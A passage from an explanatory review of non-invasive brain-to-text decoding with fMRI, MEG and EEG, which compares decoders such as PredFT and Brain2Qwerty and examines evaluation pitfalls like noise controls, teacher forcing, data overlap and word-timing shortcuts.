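A difference of that many standard deviations rules out luck, but the improvement in meaning may still be small. The standard deviation measures only how much the baseline score varies from one random text to another, and when it varies very little, even a small improvement can span many standard deviations. In a later comparison of fMRI decoders, Tang's method scored about 81 out of 100, while a different decoder with scrambled input scored about 78. The two scores come from different generators, so the three-point gap is only a rough guide.

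A 20-second window also holds about 50 words, so a decoder can score well by finding the right topic even if it mixes up who did what to whom.

Antonello and colleagues proposed another measure, which doesn't compare texts. They rank the true passage among a set of wrong ones by how well each explains the scan, then take the base-2 logarithm of the true passage's rank. If the true passage ranks eighth out of 1,024, the scan has supplied about 7 bits of information, because finding the passage among 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits and finding it among the top eight takes 3. This measures how far the recording narrows the possibilities, whether or not the decoder can write good English. However, the true passage must be in the set, so this is a form of identification.

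### Going straight from scan to text

Tang's decoder uses the scan only to evaluate text that a language model has proposed. Several newer systems instead feed the scan into a neural network that generates the text.

One of them is PredFT, which Yin, Ye and Li (2024), in *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data*, first described and later published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its main network takes ten scans, covering 20 seconds, and produces words one at a time, each based on the scans and the words so far. A side network receives only brain regions that the researchers associate with predicting upcoming speech. During training it has to produce words that the listener hasn't heard yet, and it passes its internal representation to the main network. The two train together by minimising

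L = L_main + λ L_side

where each L measures how badly that network predicted its words, and λ sets the weight of the side task. When training ends, the part of the side network that produces future words is discarded, and the rest stays.

Yin and colleagues compared PredFT with Tang's decoder, MapGuide and BrainLLM on three people from the Texas dataset. MapGuide keeps Tang's search but improves the mapping between scans and text. BrainLLM turns the scans into embeddings and includes them in the prompt to Llama 2, a Meta language model. The table gives the range of scores across the three people. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true text, with a penalty for output that is too short.

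| Decoder | BLEU-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tang's decoder | 22–23 | 80.8–81.5 |
| BrainLLM | 24–25 | 83.3–83.8 |
| MapGuide | 26–27 | 82.7–82.8 |
| PredFT | 32–35 | 82.1–83.5 |
| PredFT with the scans in shuffled order | 19–20 | 77.7–78.2 |

PredFT's scores fall when the scans are out of order, so it does use them. But its lead over the other decoders depends on the measure. It is well ahead on BLEU-1, while BrainLLM does slightly better on BERTScore for two of the three people. In BLEU-1, matching "and" counts as much as matching "dream", and PredFT's output contains a lot of short, common words. The corresponding score for runs of four words is below 2 for every decoder.

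The samples that Yin and colleagues print are hard to read. In one story the narrator says an experience "was more real than any dream he had ever had". PredFT's version begins "It's a more than normal just good dream about to said". Recovering the word "dream" from ten blurred scans is impressive, but the sentence is nonsense. Yin and colleagues observe that decoders built like Tang's produce fluent sentences but often miss the meaning, while networks like PredFT are less fluent but pick up some key concepts. Garbled output is safer in one respect, because nobody would mistake it for a transcript.

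The designers' explanation of why PredFT works is less certain. BLEU-1 was 26 to 28 without the side network and fell to between 20 and 22 when the side network used randomly chosen regions, so the choice of region does matter. However, for the Texas recordings the chosen region was the one labelled "auditory", so the gain may come from giving the network a cleaner signal from the areas that process speech, and have little to do with prediction.

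Yin and colleagues also found that decoders on another dataset made more mistakes on the last words spoken during each scan than on the first. They suggest that fMRI samples too slowly to capture the last words. This explanation is doubtful because the blood response to every word lasts for several scans, and they concede that the delay in this response complicates it.

### Long stories and long lists

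A network that reads a long recording all at once tends to produce text that drifts away from the story. *Brain-Inspired fMRI-to-Text Decoding via Incremental and Wrap-up Language Modeling* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits the recording into segments and decodes them in order. After each segment, the system summarises the text so far and uses the summary as background for the next one. It outperformed earlier methods by a wider margin on longer recordings. In the group's conference slides (2025), removing the segment-by-segment decoding reduced performance more than removing any other component, and real scans gave better output than noise.

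A correct summary helps, but a wrong one will cause errors in later segments. The slides also list the name "Pie Man" and a line of mock Latin among the decoded phrases. Other fMRI decoders miss names and rare phrases, so before crediting the scans with these, one would want to know that the text generator was not trained on that story. Outperforming noise shows that the scans contribute something, but not that they supplied these words.

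In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025) ranked passages instead of generating text, partly because scores for generated text would depend heavily on the generator. They used contrastive training on recordings from eight listeners. For each moment in a new story, a network predicted an embedding from the scans and ranked about 2,000 passages by their similarity to it. For the three people with 13.5 hours of training data, the right passage was in the top ten 27% of the time on average, and 36% for the best of them. For the other five, who had about four hours each, the average was 6%. These scores measure identification, so comparing them with PredFT's BLEU-1 can't show which decoder is better.

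They put chance at 0.05%, but that is the probability of ranking the right passage first out of 2,000. The probability of ranking it in the top ten is 0.5%, and the result is still more than fifty times that. The correction matters more for BrainLLM, which they tested as a baseline, because its 1.6% is only about three times chance. The passages also overlap, because each covers eight seconds and a new one starts every two. A decoder that finds roughly the right moment will therefore rank several neighbouring passages near the top.

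Accuracy improves with more hours of recordings from the same person, and it was still rising at 13.5 hours. Training one decoder on all eight people did not improve accuracy, and it made little difference whether they had heard the same stories. Jalouzot and colleagues think that data from hundreds of participants might change this.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of story. For the listener with the best results, the decoder ranked the right passage in its top ten 51% of the time for the ten easiest stories and 15% for the ten hardest. The easy stories were chatty personal tales in short sentences, while the hard ones were more reflective and used longer sentences. The top-ranked passages also resembled the true one slightly more in grammar than in vocabulary, which doesn't fit well with the usual claim that fMRI decoders recover meaning and lose form. Language model embeddings contain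 both meaning and form, so a decoder can find the right passage by matching its style.

### What larger language models changed

Language models have improved enormously since GPT-1, but fMRI decoders have improved only modestly as a result. The gains depend on what the decoder uses the language model for.

Antonello and colleagues kept GPT-1 to propose the words but took the embeddings for the encoding model from Llama 2, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. The average score rose from 16.0 to 17.5 standard deviations above the baseline. Combining 20 decodings helped more. They trained 20 versions of the encoding model, each with one story missing from its training data, decoded the scans with each version, and then searched for the text closest in meaning to all 20 results. This raised the score to 19.6 with GPT-1's embeddings and 22.8 with Llama 2's. Combining the results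 tends to cancel out mistakes peculiar to one version and preserve themes that appear in many.

Even larger language models may not improve the encoding model much. Oota and colleagues found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted fMRI responses as well as models with 14 billion, while those with about 1.5 billion did worse. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that predictions keep improving as models grow, but its recordings came from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients, who listened to a 30-minute story. fMRI may be too blurred to show the finer distinctions that larger models make.

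Better word suggestions also bring a small gain. In July 2026 Suvakovic and colleagues rebuilt Tang's decoder with 15,000 voxels instead of 10,000, and used GPT-2 instead of GPT-1 to suggest words. They report an 11% improvement on METEOR, a score that counts matching words and gives some credit for synonyms, after picking the better of two configurations for each test story. With one configuration throughout, the score rose from 0.134 to 0.144, or about 7%. Both figures come from one person and three stories.

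The least encouraging results come from using a large model to write the text directly. Oota and colleagues tried Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion model did best on every measure, though their table and text disagree about which did worst. Even the best model had a word error rate of 422%. The number of corrections can't exceed the length of the longer text, so its output must on average have been more than four times as long as the original. Their claim that the decoder reliably preserves meaning is too generous, because it is based on a BERTScore of about 0.83, and PredFT reached 0.78 with shuffled scans.

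Suvakovic and colleagues also tested whether a modern model could beat the older method. They connected the scans to the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and had it choose the next word of a story from 100 options. It was right 43% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. It was still right about 43% of the time when they replaced every scan with zeros, because it had been predicting the next word from the preceding text. When they removed that text, accuracy fell to roughly zero. On whole stories, Llama's METEOR score was 0.029, compared with 0.149 for their improved version of Tang's decoder, although they tested the two systems on different people and under different rules.

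This was not a strong test of what large models can do. The researchers used a small Llama model, and to save memory they averaged the voxels in randomly chosen groups of five, which must have destroyed much of the signal before it reached Llama. But any model that is very good at predicting text has little to gain from a noisy scan during training, so it can learn to ignore the scan. *BIT-LLM*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the same risk and tries to reduce it by giving the language model repeated access to the brain data as it generates text. Tang's decoder can't ignore the scan in the same way, because it ranks every proposed continuation by how well that continuation predicts the scan.

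Antonello and colleagues also estimated how much better decoding could get. They scanned people hearing the same story ten times and used the average response to nine hearings, instead of the encoding model's prediction, to predict the response to the remaining one. An encoding model could hardly do better. From these comparisons they conclude that a practical fMRI text decoder is probably possible with better algorithms. Their estimate is based on how well the true passage could be identified from the scans among a set of alternatives, in three people who had each spent about 20 hours in the scanner. It is good evidence that fMRI recordings contain more information about a story than current decoders extract, but writing the story out without a list that includes the true passage is harder.

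## How much language can MEG and EEG recover from outside the skull?

MEG and EEG, unlike fMRI, are fast enough in principle to follow speech word by word, or typing letter by letter. But the signals are weak and blurred by the time they reach the sensors. In June 2026 researchers at Meta reported a decoder that gets 61% of words right on average from MEG recordings of volunteers typing. Most of the useful signal came from their finger movements. Decoders do much worse with speech that people only hear.

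### Matching a recording to the speech a person heard

Much of this field builds on *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022), which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its method feeds a neural network three seconds of MEG or EEG from someone listening to speech. The network's first layer combines the sensor signals according to the sensors' positions on the head, the second adjusts for differences between people, and later layers pick out patterns over time. A second network, wav2vec 2.0, trained to represent speech from raw audio, converts the same three seconds of sound into an embedding. Contrastive training then teaches the first network to match each brain recording to the embedding of the sound the person was hearing.

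To test the network, the researchers gave it a new recording and ranked more than 1,000 speech segments by how well each matched the recording. On two MEG datasets, the right segment was in the top ten 72% and 67% of the time, and in first place 44% and 36% of the time. On two EEG datasets, the top-ten figures were 19% and 31%. A model that guessed at random scored 2% on the MEG data.

Most of the accuracy depended on how the researchers set up the training task. A network trained contrastively, to pick out the right spectrogram from a batch, did about three times as well as a basic model trained without this method. Replacing the spectrograms with speech representations from wav2vec 2.0 raised accuracy by another 16 percentage points.

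The software identifies the speech segment from a list of candidates. D'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), whose own method decodes heard speech word by word, point out in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* that the software needs the true segment at test time. The list for the better MEG result had nearly 1,600 entries, according to *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025). Narrowing 1,600 candidates to ten takes about 7 bits of information. Three seconds of speech contain seven or eight words, and transcribing them from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words would take about 75 bits without help from a language model. The software could also be matching the rhythm of the speech, since few three-second segments have their pauses and stressed syllables in the same places.

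Reconstructing the sound itself is harder. *MindVoice* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says that intelligible reconstruction from recordings outside the skull "remains elusive". It reports that the audio from earlier systems has a spectrum similar to the original, but listeners can't understand it.

### Typed sentences

Meta's researchers got further by recording people who were producing language instead of hearing it. For *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 skilled typists in Spain. Twenty typed during MEG and twenty during EEG, with five doing both, for a little under an hour each. Volunteers read a Spanish sentence on a screen one word at a time, saw a cross for 1.5 seconds, and then typed the sentence from memory. No letters appeared as they typed. They kept their eyes on a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke, so that eye movements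 wouldn't reveal the text.

The decoder, Brain2Qwerty, has three stages. The first takes a half-second window around each keystroke, from 0.2 seconds before it to 0.3 seconds after, and estimates which of 29 keys the person pressed. The second is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which revises those estimates by looking at the whole sentence. The third is a simple language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia, which predicts each letter from the few before it. The final choice maximises

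log P(letter | recording) + 5 log P(letter | preceding letters)

The weight of 5 gives the language model a lot of influence. One sentence, which means "the benefit outweighs the risks", changed as follows.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Shown on the screen | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS |
| Typed by the volunteer | EL BEMEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESFOS |
| First network alone | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII |
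| With the transformer | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO |
| With the language model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS |

The final version is correct even where the volunteer mistyped. The researchers encouraged this by training the network to predict the key the volunteer should have pressed.

The character error rate averaged 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Individual results with MEG ranged from 19% to 45%. The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 gives slightly lower averages of 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

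The sentences made the task easier than ordinary writing. There were only 128, and the researchers held back a tenth, about 13, for testing. All the examples that Lévy and colleagues print follow much the same pattern of article, noun, verb, article, noun. A network can learn that pattern, and the error rate for articles and similar words was already down to 17% before the language model made any corrections. For words that never appeared in training, it was 68%. The network did no better than chance on the letters z, k and w, which are rare in Spanish.

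Brain2Qwerty also needed the exact time of each keystroke, which reveals how many characters the sentence has, and possibly more. The volunteers typed a character every 0.4 seconds on average, so neighbouring half-second windows often overlap, and a network could infer the rhythm of the typing from the overlap. The 2025 paper doesn't test how much this timing contributes. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) tested it in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* by replacing the MEG with artificial signals that kept the same overlaps. Accuracy, averaged over the different characters, was 6.8%, compared with 34.9% for real MEG and 3.45% for guessing, so timing explains very little of the result.

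### Signals from the hands

Live Science's headline for the work, *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, is misleading. The researchers chose the sentences, the volunteers memorised them, and the decoder used brain activity that accompanied real finger movements.

Several of Lévy and colleagues' results suggest that movement is the main source of the decoded signal. A simple classifier distinguished left-hand from right-hand keystrokes in the MEG with 74% accuracy, and was most accurate 40 milliseconds after the keypress. When Brain2Qwerty got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a key near the correct one, with a correlation of 0.73 between distance and confusion. When the researchers sorted the first network's internal representations into two groups without using the letter labels, the groups corresponded to the left and right halves of the keyboard.

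They also suggest that higher-level thinking plays a part, because without the language model, the decoder's error rate was 65% for mistyped characters and 38% for correct ones. Finger movements could explain this gap more simply. If someone means to type N and hits M, the finger moves to M but the output is scored against N, so a decoder that read only finger movements would also score worse on mistakes.

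The decoder therefore gets no usable signal when a person composes a sentence in their head with their hands still. This also limits its medical use. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that fully paralysed people, whom the technology is meant to help, can't type. They might still try to, as users of speech implants try to talk. But some of the signal after each keystroke may come from feeling the key, and someone who can't move their fingers would not produce that part. Lévy and colleagues propose adapting the task to imagined typing, or building a decoder that transfers from healthy people to patients.

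### Ten times more data per person

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of Brain2Qwerty that no longer needs the keystroke times. Nine healthy volunteers each spent ten hours in a MEG scanner and together typed about 22,000 English sentences, which were far more varied than the first set. They heard each sentence, paused and typed it without seeing the text.

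*Text Without Typing* describes the new design, in which an encoder turns the continuous recording into a string of characters, including the spaces. A second network, the aligner, groups the encoder's character embeddings into words and converts each group into an embedding that Alibaba's language model Qwen3 can use. Qwen3 then uses the rough string and the word embeddings to write the corrected sentence. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the volunteers' recordings for this purpose. They also had AI agents try out changes to the code, and engineers chose the final settings.

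Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports an average word accuracy of 61% across nine volunteers and 78% for the best one, or word error rates of 39% and 22%. For the best volunteer, The Decoder reports that 28% of sentences were perfect and 47% had at most one wrong word. Meta says more than half had at most one wrong word.

Meta also contrasts its 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% matches the word accuracy of the fMRI decoder for stories, but that decoder is designed to produce a paraphrase and works without help from finger movements. The Decoder lists simpler ways of processing the same typing data, which are a fairer comparison.

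| Method | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| Encoder with a letter-based language model, as in version 1 | 26% | 43% |
| Full version 2, with Qwen3 | 31% | 39% |

Qwen3 lowers the word error rate by only four points compared with the older, letter-based language model, and it gets more characters wrong. When the signal is poor, it writes a fluent sentence that has little to do with the recording. One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". The letter-based model would probably have produced an obviously garbled string.

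More data made a bigger difference. According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to roughly 25% with all 90. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data lowers the error rate by about the same amount. Here that amount is 11 or 12 percentage points, so 180 hours might bring the rate down to around 14%. The trend can't continue much further, because the error rate can't fall below zero, and nobody knows where it will flatten out.

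Training on all the volunteers' data together also helped, lowering the median word error rate from 66.5%, when the system trained on each person alone, to 47.8%. If the 47.8% figure describes the finished system, most volunteers had error rates noticeably higher than the 39% average.

Meta calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder and The Next Web report that it doesn't yet work in real time. The Next Web also says the design depends on knowing when each key is pressed, but this was true only of the first version.

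Implants are still far more accurate than MEG and EEG. Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that turns attempted typing into text, and The Decoder reports a word error rate below 2% for implanted typing systems. Those results come from people with paralysis, whereas everyone in the Brain2Qwerty experiments could type normally.

### A hundred hours of listening

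To find out what far more data can do for decoding heard speech, Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) at Oxford released *LibriBrain100*, which contains 104 hours of MEG from people listening to English. About 80 hours come from one volunteer, who heard every Sherlock Holmes book, 30 podcast stories and thousands of short test sentences. Another 32 people each listened to two Sherlock Holmes chapters, which took about 40 minutes per person. The next-largest comparable collection has 10 hours per person.

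In the modest standard test on this dataset, the software receives the recording and the moment a word began, then ranks 50 common words. It succeeds if the right word is in the top ten, which guessing would achieve 20% of the time. The score gives the 50 words equal weight so that very common ones don't dominate. With a decoder called MEG-XL, Mantegna and colleagues averaged 47% for the main volunteer across the four kinds of material.

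In November 2026, Yang and Duan (2026), who work for a company called Uploading, raised this to 64% in *Technical Report on RUNE*. About 7 points of the 17-point gain came from fixing two bugs in the released code, one of which left a source of random noise on during testing. Nearly 6 points came from differences in how they set up and trained the original system. A better rule for ranking the words added almost 4 points, and a language model added 0.14.

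The old ranking rule never put "the", "of", "we", "for" or "she" in the top ten, although it put "were" there 43% of the time. The new rule fixed that but didn't improve the first choice, which was right only about 12% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, the decoder would get five words in a row right about once in 40,000 attempts. The 64% is probably a little optimistic, because Yang and Duan chose their system partly based on results on the test data.

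Mantegna and colleagues also tested whether one person's recordings help to decode another's. Adding the main volunteer's 80 hours to the training data raised accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 points, and the gain persisted when some of them contributed only 10 minutes of their own. If the gain came from brain activity that people share, a decoder would need very little training on each new person. However, MEG-XL and RUNE both process overlapping windows together, so they can infer how long each word lasted. Word duration is the same for every listener, so some of the gain may come from it rather than from brain activity.

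Mantegna and colleagues left out a benchmark for turning the recordings into free text because they considered progress on that problem too uneven for any single result to serve as a reference point.

### The gist of a sentence

fMRI decoders do better on gist than on exact words, so MEG might as well. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, tested this on 62 hours of Sherlock Holmes from the same main volunteer. Their network converts the MEG for a whole sentence into one embedding that stands for its meaning, with no information about when each word began.

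A second model then turns the embedding back into text by repeated correction. It writes a guess, computes that guess's embedding, compares it with the one predicted from the MEG recording, and revises the wording to bring the two closer. This works well when the embedding is exact, so the weak point is the prediction from MEG.

Contrastive training was not enough for this, because it only rewards predictions for being closer to the correct embedding than to the others, and the text model needs the predicted embedding itself to be accurate. Landau and colleagues therefore added several penalties, including one on the distance between the predicted and true embeddings. They also chose a type of embedding that depends relatively little on sentence length, because the network could otherwise have scored well from the length of the recording alone.

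Even with 62 hours of MEG from one cooperative listener, the system produced text only slightly closer to the story than the text it produced from noise. On 172 sentences from a recording session kept out of training, the average BERTScore was 0.830 with MEG and 0.819 with noise. The word error rate was 193% with MEG and 265% with noise. An existing decoder that uses sound instead of meaning as its intermediate step scored 0.828 on BERTScore with MEG and 0.825 with noise.

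### Why EEG lags behind MEG

The skull conducts electricity poorly and spreads the brain's voltages over a wide area of scalp, while magnetic fields pass through it almost unchanged. MEG sensors therefore receive a sharper signal than EEG electrodes. In the first typing experiment, the worst MEG volunteer had a lower character error rate (45%) than the best EEG volunteer (61%).

The comparison between MEG and EEG isn't perfectly fair, because most of the volunteers used only one of the two machines, and the MEG scanner had 306 sensors while the EEG cap had 61 electrodes. The number of sensors probably isn't the main reason for the gap, though, since The Decoder reports that the second Brain2Qwerty worked nearly as well with half the sensors.

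Better software has so far widened the gap between MEG and EEG. Compared with EEGNet, a standard network for brain recordings, Brain2Qwerty cut the character error rate by a factor of 2.25 with MEG but only 1.14 with EEG. Because the EEG contained so little information, the language model made up much of the text. In one of the best EEG examples, a volunteer typed "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" (roughly, "the presence of the types imposes the challenges"). The output was "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which consists of real Spanish words but makes no sense.

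EEG is far more portable than MEG. The MEG scanners in these studies fill a room and need magnetic shielding, because the brain's magnetic fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Their superconducting sensors work only when liquid helium keeps them extremely cold, and the person's head has to stay inside a rigid helmet. An ordinary keyboard would have disturbed the recording, so Lévy and colleagues used a special one and replaced its springs with silver ones. They also had to exclude one volunteer because of a piece of metal.

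Newer sensors called optically pumped magnetometers work at room temperature and can sit directly on the head. Both Brain2Qwerty teams see them as the way to make the technique usable outside the laboratory. The sensors would make the scanner wearable, but they generally still need shielding from outside magnetic fields.

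## How do researchers test whether decoded words come from the brain?

Researchers can replace the brain recording with something meaningless and check how much worse the decoder performs. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on a well-known EEG system, and the system's score didn't fall. In 2026 a similar test showed that an influential MEG decoder could get most of its accuracy from the lengths of the words. The teams that built the two systems had used real recordings and kept the test sentences out of training.

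### When the prior outweighs the recording

Suppose a patient tries to say "I'd like some wafers". The language model gives "I'd like some water" 20 times the probability of that sentence, while the recording favours "wafers" by 3 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, as in the example of the nurse and the letter:

(20 / 1) × (1 / 3) ≈ 6.7

The decoder prints "water" at odds of about 6.7 to 1, but it would print the same word without any recording, at odds of 20 to 1.

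If the language model's odds are accurate, patients who say one of these two sentences ask for water 20 times out of 21. When the recording never favours either sentence by more than 3 to 1, the decoder prints "water" every time and is right 95% of the time, just as it would be with the electrodes unplugged. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the recording contributed anything. A more useful measure is how far accuracy drops without the recording. Image generators raise the same problem when they invent detail.

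*Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study of people who spoke phrases aloud while electrodes on the cortex recorded their brain activity, had already measured this drop by comparing its decoder with one trained on mismatched data. The researchers shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The second decoder showed how well the dictionary and language model did by themselves.

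### Text from EEG

*Open Vocabulary Electroencephalography-To-Text Decoding and Zero-shot Sentiment Classification* (Wang and Ji, 2021) describes an attempt to turn the EEG of people reading into text, using a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments. Earlier systems were limited to a few hundred words. The data came from ZuCo, a public set of recordings from 30 people who read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences at their own pace. An eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at, so the software could match a stretch of EEG to each word. A network converted the EEG into embeddings for BART, a language model that then wrote the sentence.

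The decoder's BLEU-1 score was 40.1, and some of its output was striking. For a sentence about George W. Bush's younger brother, it produced "son brother of President George W. Bush".

The test was much easier than it looked. BART writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the EEG and on the words before it:

P(sentence | EEG) = Πₜ P(wordₜ | EEG, words before t)

In real use, a decoder's input includes the words it has already written. In this test, the software supplied the correct earlier words instead, even when the decoder had written something else. This technique, called teacher forcing, is standard in training, but nobody has the correct words when decoding a new recording. By the time the decoder had to produce "Bush", its input already included "President George W." and an earlier mention of the Bush family.

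Jo and colleagues repeated the test with and without this help. They also replaced the EEG with random numbers during training, testing or both. These are the BLEU-1 scores for BART on one combination of texts:

| Training input | Test input | Correct earlier words supplied | Decoder's own earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
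| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Supplying the correct words nearly tripled the score. A separate and more serious problem, shown by the noise results, was that the EEG added nothing even when the decoder had to use its own words. The decoder had apparently learned how Wikipedia biographies tend to begin. When given the EEG of someone reading that a film was not particularly good, it wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and when given noise, it wrote about a man's education at the University of Virginia.

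On the project's code page, *EEG To Text*, the maintainers now acknowledge an unintentional bug in the evaluation, thank the critics and link to the critics' corrected version. In their journal article, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), the critics conclude that many such models do as well on noise as on EEG recordings, or better.

Despite these results, EEG may still contain information about language. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that eight models scored about the same on ZuCo whether they were given EEG or noise, but attributed this to the dataset. EEG changes from day to day, and ZuCo's readers didn't repeat the same sentences across sessions. They therefore recorded two volunteers over eight days as the volunteers read Chinese sentences and silently repeated them. Each sentence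 came up 4 or 16 times.

The researchers scored the correlation between the embedding predicted from the EEG and the sentence's true embedding. The best model reached 17%, compared with 6.5% for noise. They present this as evidence that EEG-to-text is feasible, but the volunteers had rehearsed the test sentences in other sessions, and the models had trained on those sessions. When the researchers used new sentences instead, the best model's score fell to 7.0%, almost the same as noise. The results therefore support the weaker claim that the EEG may have helped the models recognise familiar sentences, with no sign that it helped with new ones.

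The noise scores also raise doubt because, for all eight models, they match the noise scores on ZuCo to two decimal places. Such a match would be very unlikely if the researchers had run a new noise test on the Chinese sentences.

### Test sentences that were already in the training data

In many datasets, different people hear the same stories, so a decoder can still be tested on text it saw in training, even when the test recordings were held back. *Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this overlap on an fMRI decoder called UniCoRN.

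| What the researchers held back for testing | Test text also in training | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen scans | 100% | 73 |
| All scans from certain people | 100% | 55 |
| All scans of certain stories | 0% | 26 |

Testing a decoder on people left out of its training shows whether it works on a new brain. But the decoder had already trained on every test story through other people's scans. Its score on these stories rose from 50 to 55 with longer training, while longer training made no difference with new stories. This suggests that it was memorising the text. Yin, Yu and colleagues recommend keeping both the test people and the test texts out of training.

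### Word length as a hidden clue

D'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, avoided both of these mistakes. They kept every test sentence out of training, including other people's recordings of it, and did not use a pretrained language model to write the output. Their data covered five million words that people had heard or read in English, French or Dutch during EEG or MEG. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, and several other groups built on the method.

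The software uses the time each word began to cut out the three seconds of recording that follow. One network processes each window separately. A second network, a transformer, then revises the results for the whole sentence together and produces an embedding for each word. The decoder outputs the vocabulary word with the closest embedding. For "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle", it produced "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall". Processing whole sentences improved accuracy by about 50% on average compared with processing each word separately.

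Jayalath and Parker Jones found another explanation for this improvement in September 2026. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. If the next word starts 0.2 seconds later, its window contains the same signal as the previous one, shifted by 0.2 seconds. Simple arithmetic can recover the shift d:

d = the value of ℓ that minimises Σ (xᵢ[n + ℓ] − xᵢ₊₁[n])²

Here xᵢ[n] is sample n of window i, and the sum runs over the samples and sensors. The shift is the time between the starts of the two words. At 50 samples a second, it might be 8 samples for "the" and 35 for "remarkable". In these recordings, the correlation between the shift and the first word's length was 0.90. A network that has learned how long different words usually last can therefore use the shift to rule out many words, whatever the brain was doing.

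To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the main volunteer's MEG recordings from LibriBrain100 with an artificial signal unrelated to the speech, and cut that signal at the same word onsets. The decoder had to choose among 50 common words, each weighted equally.

| Input | First choice correct |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence decoded together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
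| Only the time between word onsets | 22.9% |
| Real MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal without overlaps | 5.8% |
| Guessing | 2.0% |

The network scored almost as well with the artificial signal as with the real brain recording. The 5.8% is above chance, probably because in that test the network still processed a whole sentence at once and could use each word's position. The separate-word decoder couldn't do this, so its 9.5% is better compared with the chance level of 2%. By that comparison, the MEG recording does contribute to the decoding, but far less than one might infer from the 22.3%.

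The result held for 32 other listeners and on two other datasets. Two of the original study's nine datasets also provide a natural experiment. In those two, people read words that appeared on a screen at a constant rate, so word length couldn't be inferred from timing. They were the only datasets in which processing the whole sentence hadn't helped.

Jayalath and Parker Jones also retrained the decoder on sentences with no overlaps, and joint processing no longer gave any advantage. This test is less conclusive because they had to build each sentence from words recorded at different moments, which also removed any real brain activity that carries over from one word to the next. Joint processing might still help if researchers could preserve that activity without revealing the timing. That is difficult in natural speech, because trimming each window to the length of its word also reveals the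 timing.

The discovery affects much of the recent MEG research, including earlier work by Jayalath himself. D'Ascoli checked a draft of the critique.

### Decoding each word separately

The repair is to decode every word on its own, so the network never has two windows to compare. The resulting system, SimpleB2T, has about a tenth as many parameters as the original. It makes up for the weak signal by averaging several recordings of the same word and by adding a language model, Qwen3. It looks for the sentence with the highest total:

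Σᵢ (brain score for word i) + λ log P(sentence)

This is the same kind of sum that the speech implants use, with λ as the language model's weight.

For the main test, the researchers wrote 100 short requests that a patient might make, using a vocabulary of 92 words. They assembled a recording for each request from MEG of the LibriBrain100 volunteer hearing the individual words in stories and other material, so nobody listened to the requests themselves. The MEG came from sessions kept out of training. The table gives word error rates.

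| Decoder | One recording per word | Five recordings per word |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Original joint decoder with language model | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| SimpleB2T | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| SimpleB2T without the language model | | 74.3% |
| SimpleB2T with brain results assigned to the wrong words | | 88.3% |
| SimpleB2T with noise in place of MEG | | 97.1% |

With five recordings, MEG and the language model each do badly alone, but combining them halves the errors. The controls show that this improvement depends on using the right recording for each word. Noise produces random scores that pull the search towards the wrong words, making the output worse than the language model's guesses alone.

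In the "wafers" example, five independent recordings that each favour "wafers" by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 243 to 1. That would outweigh the 20 to 1 prior against it, leaving odds of about 12 to 1 for "wafers". The researchers found that the best value of λ on a separate set of sentences fell from 1.5 with one recording to 0.5 with three or more, so the decoder relied less on the prior as the brain evidence improved.

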